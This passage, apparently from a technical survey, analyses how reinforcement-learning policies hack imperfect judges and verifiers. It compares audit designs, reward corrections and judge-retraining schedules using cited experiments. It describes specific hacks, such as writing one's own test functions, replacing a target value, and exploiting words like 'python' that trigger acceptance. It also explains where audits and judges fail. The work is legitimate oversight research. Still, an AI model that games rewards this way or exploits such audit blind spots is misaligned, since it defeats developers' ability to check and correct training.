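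Real checkers' errors do cluster in this way. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used rule-based checkers to score 24,998 groups of eight mathematics answers from a small model. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so by a standard formula from survey statistics, the eight answers carry as much information about the error as 8/(1 + 7 · 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The clustering was strongest for answers with square roots, intervals or large numbers and close to zero for answers with units. Xin notes that differences in difficulty between prompts would also produce such a correlation. Because the checkers were fixed rules, the result shows that a single scorer's errors cluster but doesn't measure how much noise a refit adds.

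Random and consistent errors can affect training very differently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random flips slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistent false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted every answer close enough to the truth, by about step 50 it was accepting almost all wrong answers, and progress stopped. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the policy learned to write code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the trigger word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below its normal value, because a polite opening does not interfere with the arithmetic.

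Egashira and colleagues also found that consistent false rejections only delayed training, since the policy could learn to avoid what triggered them. Their results suggest that a refitted judge that is too generous to some format is more worrying than one that is too strict. However, they kept each error fixed for the whole run, whereas a later refit may correct a mistake before the policy has learned much from it.

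### What sets the average update

Experiments by Li and colleagues show how much the noise of a correction matters in practice. They compared ways to use a limited number of strong checks in two coding environments. In LeetCode, the policy solves programming problems and can cheat with its own test function. The strong check runs the problem's real tests. In Countdown-Code, the policy has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the main hack replaces the target with a value the policy can reach. The strong check compares the output with the original numbers and target. Every output that passes the strong check also passes the weak one, so they audited only outputs that the weak check accepted.

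| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, small added set of weights | Qwen2.5-3B, all weights |
| Outputs per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Reward if accepted (a) | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward if rejected (b) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of accepted outputs to audit | 0.33 | 0.28 |

All runs lasted 40 steps and started from models whose outputs were already about one quarter hacks.

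Suppose an audit catches a hack with probability π and changes its reward from a to c. The hack's average reward is then a + π(c − a). Li and colleagues prove that, with centred advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation, the average policy gradient depends on the audit design only through the products π(c − a). The proof uses the same linearity that makes the corrected reward unbiased. If each output's audit probability stays the same, auditing whole groups therefore gives the same average update as auditing scattered outputs, though the noise differs. Dividing the correction c − a by π makes the average update equal to that of a full audit.

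The developer must still choose c. If c is set to b, the reward of any other failure, a group can stop reinforcing hacks yet do nothing to discourage them. In a Countdown-Code group of four hacks and four ordinary failures, the judge's rewards give each hack a centred advantage of +0.5. If an audit lowers the rewards of all four hacks to 0.2, every reward in the group is equal and every advantage is zero.

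Li and colleagues instead use the reflected penalty 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. For Countdown-Code, the penalty is −0.8, which gives each hack in the group an advantage of −0.5. They deliberately depart from the expert's label by scoring a hack below an ordinary failure.

In LeetCode, using the reflected penalty instead of b as the reward for caught hacks helped even when every accepted output was audited. With b, hacks made up 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of outputs in the last ten steps of three runs, while there were none with the reflected penalty. One reason may be that many correct solutions also contained their own test function. These solutions earned full reward, which sustained the habit of writing test functions even when the labels were accurate.

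### Auditing groups with few accepted outputs

The design that Li and colleagues propose sorts a batch's groups by the number of accepted outputs and audits whole groups, starting with the lowest number, until the budget runs out. The reason is that a hack gets its largest advantage when few other outputs in its group pass. This also holds without the division by the standard deviation, and in Countdown-Code the design produced more correct outputs without it. With the division, if the judge accepts k of K outputs, each accepted one has an advantage of

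√((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 for a single accepted output, 1.68 for each of four and 0.56 for each of twelve. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives nearly the same expression, the square root of failures over passes, and notes that a rare pass gets this large advantage even if the policy reached it by luck. An audit in a group with few passes can therefore reverse a larger change to the policy than an audit elsewhere.

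Li and colleagues prove that this order minimises the advantage mass, their measure of the push towards hacks. For each group, the advantage mass is the sum of the hacks' advantages divided by the group's size. The proof assumes that the value of a label never rises with the number of accepted outputs in the group. The result holds among designs that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of accepted outputs, and give every caught hack the same reward.

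The design violates a condition of the unbiased correction because it never audits groups with many accepted outputs, so hacks in those groups keep the full reward. This makes the design biased, but it adds little noise because few of its decisions depend on chance and it never multiplies a penalty by 1/p.

In LeetCode, these low-pass audits removed hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, the hack rate over the last ten steps was 36% to 52% when groups were audited in random order and 46% to 56% when single outputs were audited at random. It was 53% without audits. The random designs did not divide by the audit probability. By a rough calculation, they failed because a hack's average reward was 3.5 + 0.33 · (−2.5 − 3.5) = 1.52, still far above the 0.5 for an ordinary failure.

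The low-pass design also needed about half as many labels, because its budget was a share of the accepted outputs and shrank as hacking disappeared. It still worked at a budget of 0.2, but at 0.1 the hack rate stayed above 40% in both runs. When b was used instead of the reflected penalty, auditing the eight lowest groups per step did no better than auditing eight random ones.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation defeats the correction

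The per-output correction relies on rare but very large penalties. In Countdown-Code, with the reflected penalty as the target and p = 0.28, a caught hack gets a reward of 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, most of that penalty disappears, because one extreme reward makes the standard deviation very large.

Li and colleagues show that no advantage in a group of K outputs can fall below −(K − 1)/√K. For a group of 8, the limit is −2.47, whether the reward is −6, −19 or −1,000. As the penalty grows, all the other outputs approach the same advantage of 1/√K (+0.35 for a group of 8), including any hacks the audit missed.

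In the group of four hacks and four failures, if an audit catches one hack, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42, each of the other three hacks gets +0.59 and each failure gets +0.17. Averaged over all audit draws, the advantage mass on hacks is +0.016, compared with −0.468 with a full audit and +0.468 with no audit. The correction therefore nearly cancels the push towards hacks but doesn't reverse it, as it should. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the correction and the full audit both give −0.25.

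Rarer audits make this worse, because a smaller p means fewer caught hacks and the penalty for each one cannot grow any further to compensate. As p approaches zero, the result approaches that of training without audits. In two Countdown-Code runs with the per-output correction, the hack rate over the last ten steps was 19.1% in the run with the division and 0.8% in the run without the division.

There is a way to keep the division and still get the right average, which is to correct the advantages after normalising them. For a group that experts audit with probability q, each output gets

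A_judge + (Z/q)(A_audit − A_judge),

where A_judge is its normalised advantage under the judge's rewards and A_audit the one after a full audit of the group. Its variance is ((1 − q)/q)(A_audit − A_judge)², the same form as for rewards. In the example group with q = 0.28, each hack gets about −5.7 if the group is in the audit and +0.94 if it is not, for an average of −0.94.

Li and colleagues take this method from a 2026 blog post by Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch*. According to Li and colleagues, the post measures the variance of random audits for coding agents, comparing audits of whole groups with audits of single attempts, and corrections of rewards with corrections of advantages. Sakib and colleagues used fixed records of attempts at software tasks and trained no policy, so they measured the noise of the estimates but not its effect on learning.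 They recommend more audits for groups with many passes, because this reduces the estimate's variance. The opposite order worked in LeetCode, where the aim was to stop hacks from spreading.

### Unbiased corrections against a less noisy design

Countdown-Code provides the clearest test of whether the noise matters. Li and colleagues compared low-pass audits with both unbiased corrections. All three methods used the reflected penalty as the target and followed the same budget rule. The per-output correction omitted the division by the standard deviation to keep its average correct. The last column shows how accuracy on 1,000 test problems differed from that of the low-pass run with the same random seed. The other two columns describe the first seed.

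| Design | Hacks in last ten steps | Labels used | Held-out accuracy relative to low-pass audits, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass audits | 0.08% | 1,403 | – |
| Per-output correction | 0.82% | 1,341 | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Group-level correction | 2.19% | 1,429 | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| Group-level correction, more audits in low-pass groups | 0.27% | 1,498 | −1.2 |
| Full audit | 0.12% | 5,089 | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |

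Both corrections suppressed hacking, but the policies they produced solved fewer problems. The average update does not explain this. On a given batch, both corrections have the full audit's gradient as their average, yet the full audit stayed within about two points of the low-pass design, which used 28% of the full audit's labels. The remaining explanations are the randomness of the corrections and the way they distribute the audits.

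Changing the distribution of audits recovered most of the loss. In one run, Li and colleagues gave groups with fewer accepted outputs a higher audit probability while keeping the group-level correction unbiased. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities. They had chosen the probabilities to reduce variance, so in this environment the least noisy allocation favoured these groups, contrary to the recommendation of Sakib and colleagues. Li and colleagues also ran the strong check on 5,250 additional outputs to choose the probabilities, and the table's label count excludes these.

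Li and colleagues did not identify how the noise reduces accuracy. Response length contributes to the gap but does not explain it. The per-output correction left between 3% and 14% of test answers unfinished at the length limit, and letting the model continue them made only 9 of 1,779 correct. The training code may also fail to preserve the right average, because it limits the length of each gradient and uses an optimiser that rescales its steps, and neither operation is linear. A rare, very large correction could therefore lose much of its effect, much as it does when a developer clips rewards.

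The projected correction of Moya and colleagues did much worse here than in the digit task. The original version ruined the policy within one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimiser. With the adapted version, hacks still rose to 65% of outputs, whereas without the projection they ended at 15%. This was a single run of a modified method, but it suggests that success on the digit task does not automatically carry over.

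Noise also limits what a developer can predict from the average update. Li and colleagues calculated the advantage mass on hacks for the starting model in 39 runs, sometimes before the run and sometimes after. Its sign correctly indicated whether hacking would disappear in 33 of the 39 cases, but its size was a poor guide to which design was better. One rule that audited only parts of groups achieved a more negative mass than the low-pass design, but ended a pilot run with 48% hacks, compared with 31% for the low-pass design. With partial audits, chance decides which of several similar hacks gets the penalty. Shuffling the penalties among the hacks in a group changed the estimated effect of a single update by about one or two times the average effect, depending on how the outputs were sampled.

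The accuracy gap is consistent across seeds, but the evidence is thin, with only three runs per design in one environment. In LeetCode, the group-level correction showed no detectable loss of accuracy, though accuracy there barely changed even when half of all outputs were hacks. All runs were short, used small models and began after hacking had emerged.

The strong check was also a cheap, reliable program that could examine about 30% of accepted outputs. Human experts make mistakes and could rarely check that many. The factor (1 − p)/p is 2.6 at p = 0.28 and 19 at p = 0.05, as in the running example, so each hack would add about seven times as much variance there. A developer with few expert labels therefore has more reason to worry about noise than these experiments indicate.

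## Retraining the judge on audit labels and the delay involved

A reward correction uses each label in one step, while retraining lets the judge apply what it learned from the label to later outputs that no expert has seen. Until it is retrained, the judge keeps rewarding the same hacks and the policy keeps learning from those rewards.

### The retraining loop

In preference training, the loop usually has three stages. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as collecting preferences on the current policy's outputs, fitting the reward model to all the preferences collected so far, and training the policy on the new reward model. With random audits, one pass through the loop looks like this:

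1. The policy produces outputs and the judge scores them.
2. The developer draws a random sample for audit and records each output's audit probability.
3. Experts return their labels.
4. If the audit probabilities differed, the developer weights each label by 1/p.
5. The developer adds the new labels to older ones and updates the judge.
6. The new judge scores the next outputs, and training continues.

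The weights matter when the developer audits suspicious outputs more often than others. Suppose again that 100 hacks and 100 correct outputs share a format and the judge cannot tell them apart, so the right score for the format is 0.5. The developer audits suspicious outputs with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.05. The suspicious outputs include 60 of the hacks and 10 of the correct outputs, so experts label about 32 hacks and 9 or 10 correct outputs. A judge fitted to the raw labels would score the format at 0.23, which would discourage the correct outputs along with the hacks. Weighting each label by 1/p brings the average back to 0.5.

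Older labels are useful because each step adds so few new ones. In the running example, only about 5 of a step's 50 labels concern hacks, and a judge trained on that step's labels alone could easily lose the ability to make distinctions it used to make. But older labels describe outputs that the policy may have stopped producing. After 20 steps, only 50 of the developer's 1,000 labels come from the current policy.

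After the update, the same version of the judge needs to score every output in a GRPO group. If the old judge scored half the group and the new judge the other half, two identical hacks could get rewards of 1 and 0, and training would reinforce one while discouraging the other. A refit can also shift or stretch a reward model's whole scale, but GRPO undoes both changes if it divides by the standard deviation.

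How soon a label affects the policy depends on the order of the stages. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a loop in which a reward model fitted to one round's labels first influences the policy in the next round. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) avoid this delay by updating the reward model on a batch's labels before training the policy on the same batch. They can do this because a large reward model supplies the labels immediately, in place of human raters.

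### What the labels can change

The easiest thing to update is the threshold or calibration curve that converts the judge's raw score into a reward. A few dozen labels can be enough because there are only one or two numbers to fit. This corrects a judge that is too generous or too strict overall, but it doesn't change the order of the scores. A threshold of 0.85 separates correct outputs that score around 0.9 from hacks that score around 0.8, but if the hacks score 0.95, every threshold that rejects them also rejects the correct outputs. In the running example, all 600 accepted outputs have a score of 1, so calibration can only lower them all to 5/6, and hacks keep the same advantage as correct outputs.

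When the judge is a language model that follows a written rubric, the developer can change the rubric. A person who sees the judge accept a lone brace as an answer can write a rule against it, and the rule applies from the next output onwards. The rule needs very few labels because the person does the generalising. It works only for faults that someone can describe, and only if the judge applies it reliably.

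Training the judge's weights can teach it distinctions that nobody has put into words, but it needs more labels and may change scores on outputs unrelated to the fault. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, compared prompting with training for judges of computer-use agents. With prompts alone, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with programmatic checks on 68% to 70% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. Adding two examples to the prompt changed agreement by at most about one point, whereas training the 4-billion-parameter model raised its agreement by 4.5 points. However, the examples only illustrated how to write a list of checks, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a rule would work if a developer wrote it after finding a specific mistake.

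Changing the judge's threshold, rubric or weights will not help when the judge lacks the necessary information. For example, a screenshot may not show whether an agent saved a file. The VeriCUA judge can send a second model to inspect the computer after the agent has finished. On OSWorld, the trained judge agreed with the programmatic checks on 74.1% of attempts without these inspections and 82.0% with up to two rounds of them.

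### Four conditions for closing a blind spot

Retraining the judge on audit labels fixes a blind spot only if the audits include examples of it and the judge can represent the difference between right and wrong outputs. The correction must also generalise to unaudited outputs, and the retrained judge must be in use before the policy shifts to producing different outputs.

Random audits eventually find any blind spot that the policy uses, but finding a rarely used one takes time. If 10 of the 1,000 outputs in each step are hacks and p = 0.05, the experts catch none of them in 60% of steps.

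If the judge cannot learn to distinguish hacks from correct outputs, training it on labels for hacks also lowers its scores for correct outputs, as in the case where both share a format. The developer then has to use a more capable model or give the judge more information, such as the reasoning behind an answer or the contents of a saved file.

A retrained judge may memorise the 5 audited hacks and still give the other 95 a score of 1. It may also learn too broad a rule and reject correct outputs. In the LeetCode runs of Li and colleagues, for example, a judge that learned to reject every test function written by the policy would have penalised many correct solutions. To check for both errors, the developer can hold out some audited outputs from retraining, including both hacks and correct outputs, and see how the new judge scores them.

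Retraining the judge on audit labels, unlike correcting the rewards, depends on what the judge can represent or learn. It also has a deadline, which depends on how fast the hack spreads.

### How far a hack spreads before the refit

Suppose hacks begin as 1% of outputs, and each training step adds 0.1 to their log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of outputs that are hacks. Constant growth is a simplification, but theory supports it when a policy chooses between two kinds of output. A natural-gradient update then changes the log-odds by the learning rate times the difference in reward, so a constant reward advantage produces constant growth. An ordinary policy gradient starts more slowly because its updates are smaller when hacks are rare.

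After t steps, the odds are (0.01/0.99) · e^(0.1t), so they double about every seven steps. The table assumes 1,000 outputs per step and audits with p = 0.05. Its last column also assumes that hacks are spread evenly across prompts.

| Steps before the refit | Share of hacks | Hacks so far | Audited hacks so far | Groups of 8 made up entirely of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 160 | 8 | 0% |
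| 20 | 6.9% | 590 | 30 | 0% |
| 50 | 60% | 8,800 | 440 | 2% |
| 92 | 99% | 45,600 | 2,280 | 92% |

Waiting to retrain the judge gives the developer more labelled hacks to train on, but the hack spreads in the meantime. Suppose retraining repairs the judge completely and the log-odds of the hack then fall as fast as they rose. If the developer retrains at step 20, the hack's share returns to 1% by step 40, after about 1,200 hacks in total. If the developer retrains at step 50, the share doesn't return to 1% until step 100, after about 18,000 hacks.

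Recovery may be much slower than this if the refit comes very late. By step 92, 92% of the groups contain only hacks. The repaired judge gives every output in such a group a score of 0, so there is no correct output to reinforce and the policy learns nothing from the group. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, 97.2% of the collapsed policy's outputs are hacks, so about 80% of its groups of 8 would contain only hacks.

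The delay includes both the refit interval and the time experts take to label outputs. Suppose the developer refits the judge every 20 steps and labels take 10 steps to come back. The refit at step 20 can use labels from only the first 10 steps, which include about 8 hacks. If 8 examples are too few for the judge to learn from, the next chance to correct it is the refit at step 40. About 83 labelled hacks are available by then, but hacks already make up 36% of the outputs.

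Actual hacks can take longer to spread. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge they had designed to accept every answer that was not in the required box. The policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Each step had 256 outputs, so these answers were less than 1% of the 38,400 outputs up to that point. Random audits at p = 0.05 would have caught about 15 of them. A developer who refitted the judge every 50 steps would have had three chances to correct it by then, although 15 examples spread over three refits might not have taught the judge much.

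### Learning the reward before or during training

The problem of an outdated judge predates the use of reinforcement learning on large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward predictor learned from their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions. Labelling, predictor training and agent training ran at the same time, so new comparisons kept improving the predictor while the agent learned.

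To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained predictors only on comparisons gathered at the beginning. Both versions used simulated labels from the true reward, 700 per run for the robot tasks and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for Atari. The early-label version did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely. They attribute the poor results to the change in the situations the agent encountered. The early comparisons taught the predictor only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

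This is strong evidence against relying only on early labels in that setting, where the agents started from random behaviour and almost everything they did later was new to the predictor. A language model already writes fluently when this training begins, and developers often penalise it for moving far from its starting point, so an early judge may stay useful for longer.

Christiano and colleagues collected a first set of labels before the agent started training. In Atari, they also trained the predictor on these labels first, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained predictor. They then made the labelling rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so steps 100 to 200 get as many labels as steps 200 to 400. This schedule suits an agent whose behaviour changes most at the start, but few audits would cover a hack that appears late. In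 one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

More recent work on language models also favours frequent refits, with qualifications. Asghari and colleagues compared a reward model trained once, one retrained every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and one updated after every batch. They state that periodic retraining helps more as the interval shrinks, but they tested only the 400-batch interval. Retraining both models from scratch also takes a lot of compute at short intervals, so they switched to small updates after each batch. With these updates, performance collapsed after a number of batches. Adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

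### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

A policy that has already exploited one judge may not recover when a better one replaces it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this over four rounds of labelling, judge training and policy training. Overoptimisation means that the judge's score keeps rising while the true quality stagnates or falls. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the true score. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Most results average eight runs.

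The judge's scores moved closer to the true scores from round to round. In the first round, true scores fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at the same distance, whichever way the researchers combined the labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Within every round, the distributions of the judge's scores and the true scores diverged again once the policy had moved well beyond the labelled outputs, so each new judge still went out of date.

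Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways to use older labels. Fitting the judge to the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest labels did worse, and so did a mixed sample the size of one round, probably because both gave the judge less data. Averaging the judges from different rounds also did worse than fitting a single judge to all the labels, although the gap narrowed with the larger judges.

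The largest risk came from continuing to train the same policy. The most reliable design restarted the policy from its original version every round, so each new judge began with a policy that had learned no exploits. When the policy carried on from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, the same obstacle that arises when a group consists entirely of hacks. Starting each round partway between the previous round's start and end points produced steady improvement, but could not correct the runs with the worst overoptimisation.

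Refitting the judge during a single run resembles the design that kept training the same policy, so these results are a warning against late refits. However, they come from small models, and each judge was used for 6,000 steps. A developer who refits more often would usually catch the policy earlier. Saving copies of the policy also helps, because the developer can return to one from before the hack spread and continue training with the new judge.

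### Labels that arrive late

A reward correction can take effect in the same step as the error, but only if the labels are ready when the policy is updated. The average reward of a hack is then correct from the first step, whereas retraining leaves the judge's error in place until the judge has learned from enough examples. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a training run that combined fast and slow responses to hacks. An automated grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the training code recalculated the group's advantages. Separate audits of the agents' attempts found weaknesses in the training tasks, which the developers then repaired. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts in the log, but that figure excludes any the grader missed.

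Human experts may need hours or days, and a training step may take minutes. The developer can hold back the update until the labels arrive, which leaves expensive hardware idle, or carry on and apply the correction later. In the second case, the residuals describe an older policy's outputs, so each one needs a further weight:

(Z/p)(y − f) · π_now(o)/π_then(o).

The developer multiplies each late residual by the ratio of the output's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled. The weighted residuals then have the same average effect as an audit of current outputs.

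In the delay example, the labels from step 0 might arrive at step 20. The current batch of 1,000 outputs then contains about 69 hacks, and the judge gives each a reward of 1. The step 0 batch contained 10 hacks, so the unweighted correction averages −10 and leaves 59 of the 69 points of undeserved reward in place. If training has made every hack 6.9 times as likely as before, the weighted correction averages −69 and cancels the whole error. But the standard deviation due to the random choice of audits is about 2.6 times what it would be if the current batch were audited.

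Long outputs make the weights harder to use. If training raises the probability of each token by 1%, a 500-token output becomes about 145 times as likely, and a few such outputs can dominate the correction. The developer can cap the weights, but this adds some bias. Weighting can't correct for a hack that was absent from the older batch, because that batch has no residuals for it.

A late audit label is still a valid example for retraining the judge, because a wrong proof remains wrong however the policy changes. The label's age affects only how much weight it should get in retraining. With limited capacity and data, the judge can't get every old and new output right, and the developer wants its errors to fall on outputs that the policy no longer produces.

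Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea without collecting any new labels. Human preferences on the starting policy's outputs train the first reward model. After a period of policy training, they fit a new reward model to the same pairs and weight each pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it:

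w(a, b) = [π_now(a)/π_start(a)] · [π_now(b)/π_start(b)].

With enough data, the weighted fit provably approaches the best reward model of its type for the current policy, while the unweighted fit generally does not, even with unlimited labels from the starting policy. The bound on the weighted fit's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so doubling that weight can require four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

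In the main experiment, models learned to summarise online posts, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the labels and judged the results. The method refitted the smaller reward model after every 100,000 training samples. A policy with 1 billion parameters won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after ordinary training. With the new method, it won 71.4% after two training stages and 73.6% after three, averaged over three runs. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with three stages.

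It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the weights. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy, so that each stage used the latest policy as the reference instead of the original. When they made only this change and kept the first reward model, the win rate in a single run rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the improvement may therefore come from letting the policy move further, and the remaining difference was measured in one run per method.

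Ackermann and colleagues also found that refitting after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples did worse than waiting for 100,000, the opposite of what Asghari and colleagues report. One likely reason is that Asghari and colleagues used new labels from the current policy at each refit, while the refits by Ackermann and colleagues added no new information. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their algorithm's second network, which predicts future reward, also contributed. They reset it at every refit, so frequent refits left it inaccurate for much of the run. GRPO has no such network and would avoid this problem. Reweighting old labels cannot teach either a judge or a correction about a hack that appears in none of the labelled pairs.

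### A judge trained online on executable outcomes

The VeriCUA judge learned from fresh attempts with reliable labels, but its training ended before the policy's began. Wang, Lu and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 1,270 verification records from a larger model, keeping only records whose verdict matched the programmatic check. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on agents' attempts at 280 OSWorld tasks, using a program to supply the correct verdicts. The reward for a correct verdict was 1 if the judge hadn't inspected the computer and 0.7 if it had. For an incorrect verdict, the reward was −0.7 without an inspection and −0.3 with one. These rewards taught the judge to inspect the computer when the screenshots were likely to mislead it.

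On separate OSWorld attempts, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the programmatic checks rose from 73.7% to 79.4% after imitation and to 82.0% after reinforcement learning. Agreement also rose from 73.5% to 77.5% on a mobile benchmark not used in its training, and from 61.5% to 62.8% on a web benchmark. The judge had therefore learned more than the answers to its training tasks, although little of what it learned carried over to the web.

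The judge was trained with agents from a fixed pool of four models. The researchers then froze the judge and used its verdicts to train one of the four with GRPO. The share of tasks that this agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, compared with 45.7% when an untrained, prompted version of the judge supplied the rewards. The study therefore tests online training of a judge, but not refitting the judge during policy training. Its labels were also far more plentiful than expert audits, because a program checked every attempt.

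The trained judge was frozen while the agent trained. It agreed with the programmatic checks more often than the prompted judge throughout, but its lead fell from 4.2 points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second. The judge may have been slowly going out of date, or the decline may be chance. The agent improved only modestly, so the judge never had to score a policy very different from those it had learned from.

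## How much each audit label buys

Label efficiency is the gain in the policy's true quality per expert label. To measure it, a developer can train one policy with the labels and one without, compare how many of their outputs experts would accept, and divide the difference by the number of labels. The first hundred labels usually improve the policy more than the next hundred, so researchers often compare two methods instead by how many labels each needs to reach the same quality.

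The developer needs labels both to find a fault and to repair it. With the same random audits, finding a fault takes the same number of labels whether the developer then corrects the reward or retrains the judge, but the number needed to repair it differs between the two.

### Finding a rare fault

In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 outputs in each step are hacks and the experts catch about 5, so they find one hack for every ten labels. If a fault affects only 0.1% of outputs, or one per step, then with p = 0.05 the experts catch it about once every 20 steps, which takes about 1,000 labels. There is a 36% chance that they see no instance in 20 steps, and the developer needs 59 steps, or about 2,950 labels, for a 95% chance of at least one catch.

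Until that first catch, the developer has no example to retrain the judge on. The corrected reward is right on average from the first step, but in any one run the policy may receive the undeserved reward of 1 for dozens of steps before an audit gives it a reward of −19.

Removing such a fault raises the share of correct outputs by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the fault matters mainly because it can spread. If it spread as fast as the hack in the delay example, the experts would catch their first instance after about 11 steps on average, when the fault made up 0.3% of outputs.

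A detector that flags suspect outputs can speed up the search. Suppose it flags 50 of the 1,000 outputs in each step, and the developer uses the same 50 labels to audit 25 of the flagged outputs and 25 of the other 950. If the fault is always among the flagged outputs, the experts find it every second step on average. If the detector always misses the fault, they find it only once every 38 steps.

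### How far a label reaches

A reward correction uses each label only once, though the penalty can also make similar outputs less likely, and that change stays in the policy. But the judge still accepts the hack, which keeps pushing the policy towards it, so the developer has to keep paying for audits. The running example uses 2,000 labels over 40 steps.

If retraining the judge on 5 audited hacks made it reject all 100 hacks, each label would correct 20 outputs in every later step. But if the retrained judge also rejected 100 correct outputs that resembled the hacks, it would make as many errors as before.

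Retraining the judge also takes more labels when there are more kinds of hack. Suppose the judge needs 30 labelled examples to learn to reject one kind. If all 100 hacks are of one kind, the experts supply those examples in about 6 steps, with 300 labels. If there are 100 unrelated kinds with one output each, they need about 600 steps and 30,000 labels. The noise that a correction adds to the batch mean is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how many hacks there are. The policy learns less from each penalty when the hacks are unrelated, but correcting rewards doesn't require 30 examples of each kind first.

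Some methods set the reach of a label explicitly. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, study a judge that picks the better of two answers. They estimate for each comparison the probability q that a human would agree with the judge. When a human checks one comparison, their method adjusts q for nearby comparisons whose estimates are still ambiguous. Supporting evidence of strength m raises the estimate to

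q + ηm(1 − q),

where η sets how strongly the evidence counts. With η = 0.5 and m = 0.4, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.6. Evidence against the judge lowers q in a similar way. The method measures nearness in a representation that it learns from a reward model's features, so if those features barely separate a hack from a correct answer, the label may spread to the wrong comparisons.

How much a label helps also depends on how the developer uses it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used real test results as labels for a language model that grades code without running it. When they trained a small model to adjust the judge's scores, the average error on the programs the judge selected fell from 0.352 to 0.146. When they instead listed the judge's past mistakes in its prompt, the error rose to 0.397.

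### The audit probabilities that suit a correction

The developer can lower the noise of a correction without buying more labels by auditing some outputs more often than others. Each residual enters the update multiplied by ∇ log π(o). Write w for the length of that vector, which is the output's weight in the update. With independent audits, the variance that auditing adds to the update is the sum over all outputs of

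((1 − p)/p) · w²(y − f)².

The developer doesn't know the residuals in advance, so let e² be the expected value of (y − f)². Since (1 − p)/p equals 1/p − 1, only the 1/p term depends on the audit probabilities. The developer therefore chooses probabilities that minimise the sum of w²e²/p and add up to the label budget B.

Raising one output's probability by a small amount δ lowers its term by about δ · w²e²/p², and some other output has to give up the same δ. At the optimum no such exchange helps, so w²e²/p² must be equal for all outputs. The audit probability is therefore proportional to we:

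p = B · we / (sum of we over all outputs).

The best audit probability for an output is proportional to its weight times e, the root-mean-square size of its residual. If this rule gives a value above 1 for some outputs, the developer audits all of them and divides the remaining budget among the rest by the same rule. When scores and labels are 0 or 1, e² is the chance that the judge is wrong, so an output that is 100 times as likely to be misjudged as another with the same weight should have only 10 times the audit probability.

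Suppose the developer of the running example can pick out 100 suspicious outputs among the 600 that the judge accepts, and 60 of them are hacks. The other 500 accepted outputs contain the remaining 40 hacks. The judge has made no mistakes among the rejected outputs, but the developer cautiously assumes an error rate of 1%. With equal weights and 50 labels, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Outputs | Number | Assumed chance of error | Audit probability | Expected audits |
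|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, suspicious | 100 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 15 |
| Accepted, other | 500 | 0.08 | 0.055 | 27 |
| Rejected | 400 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 8 |

The standard deviation of the batch mean falls from 0.044 to 0.032. With equal probabilities, the developer would need about 88 labels per step to reach 0.032.

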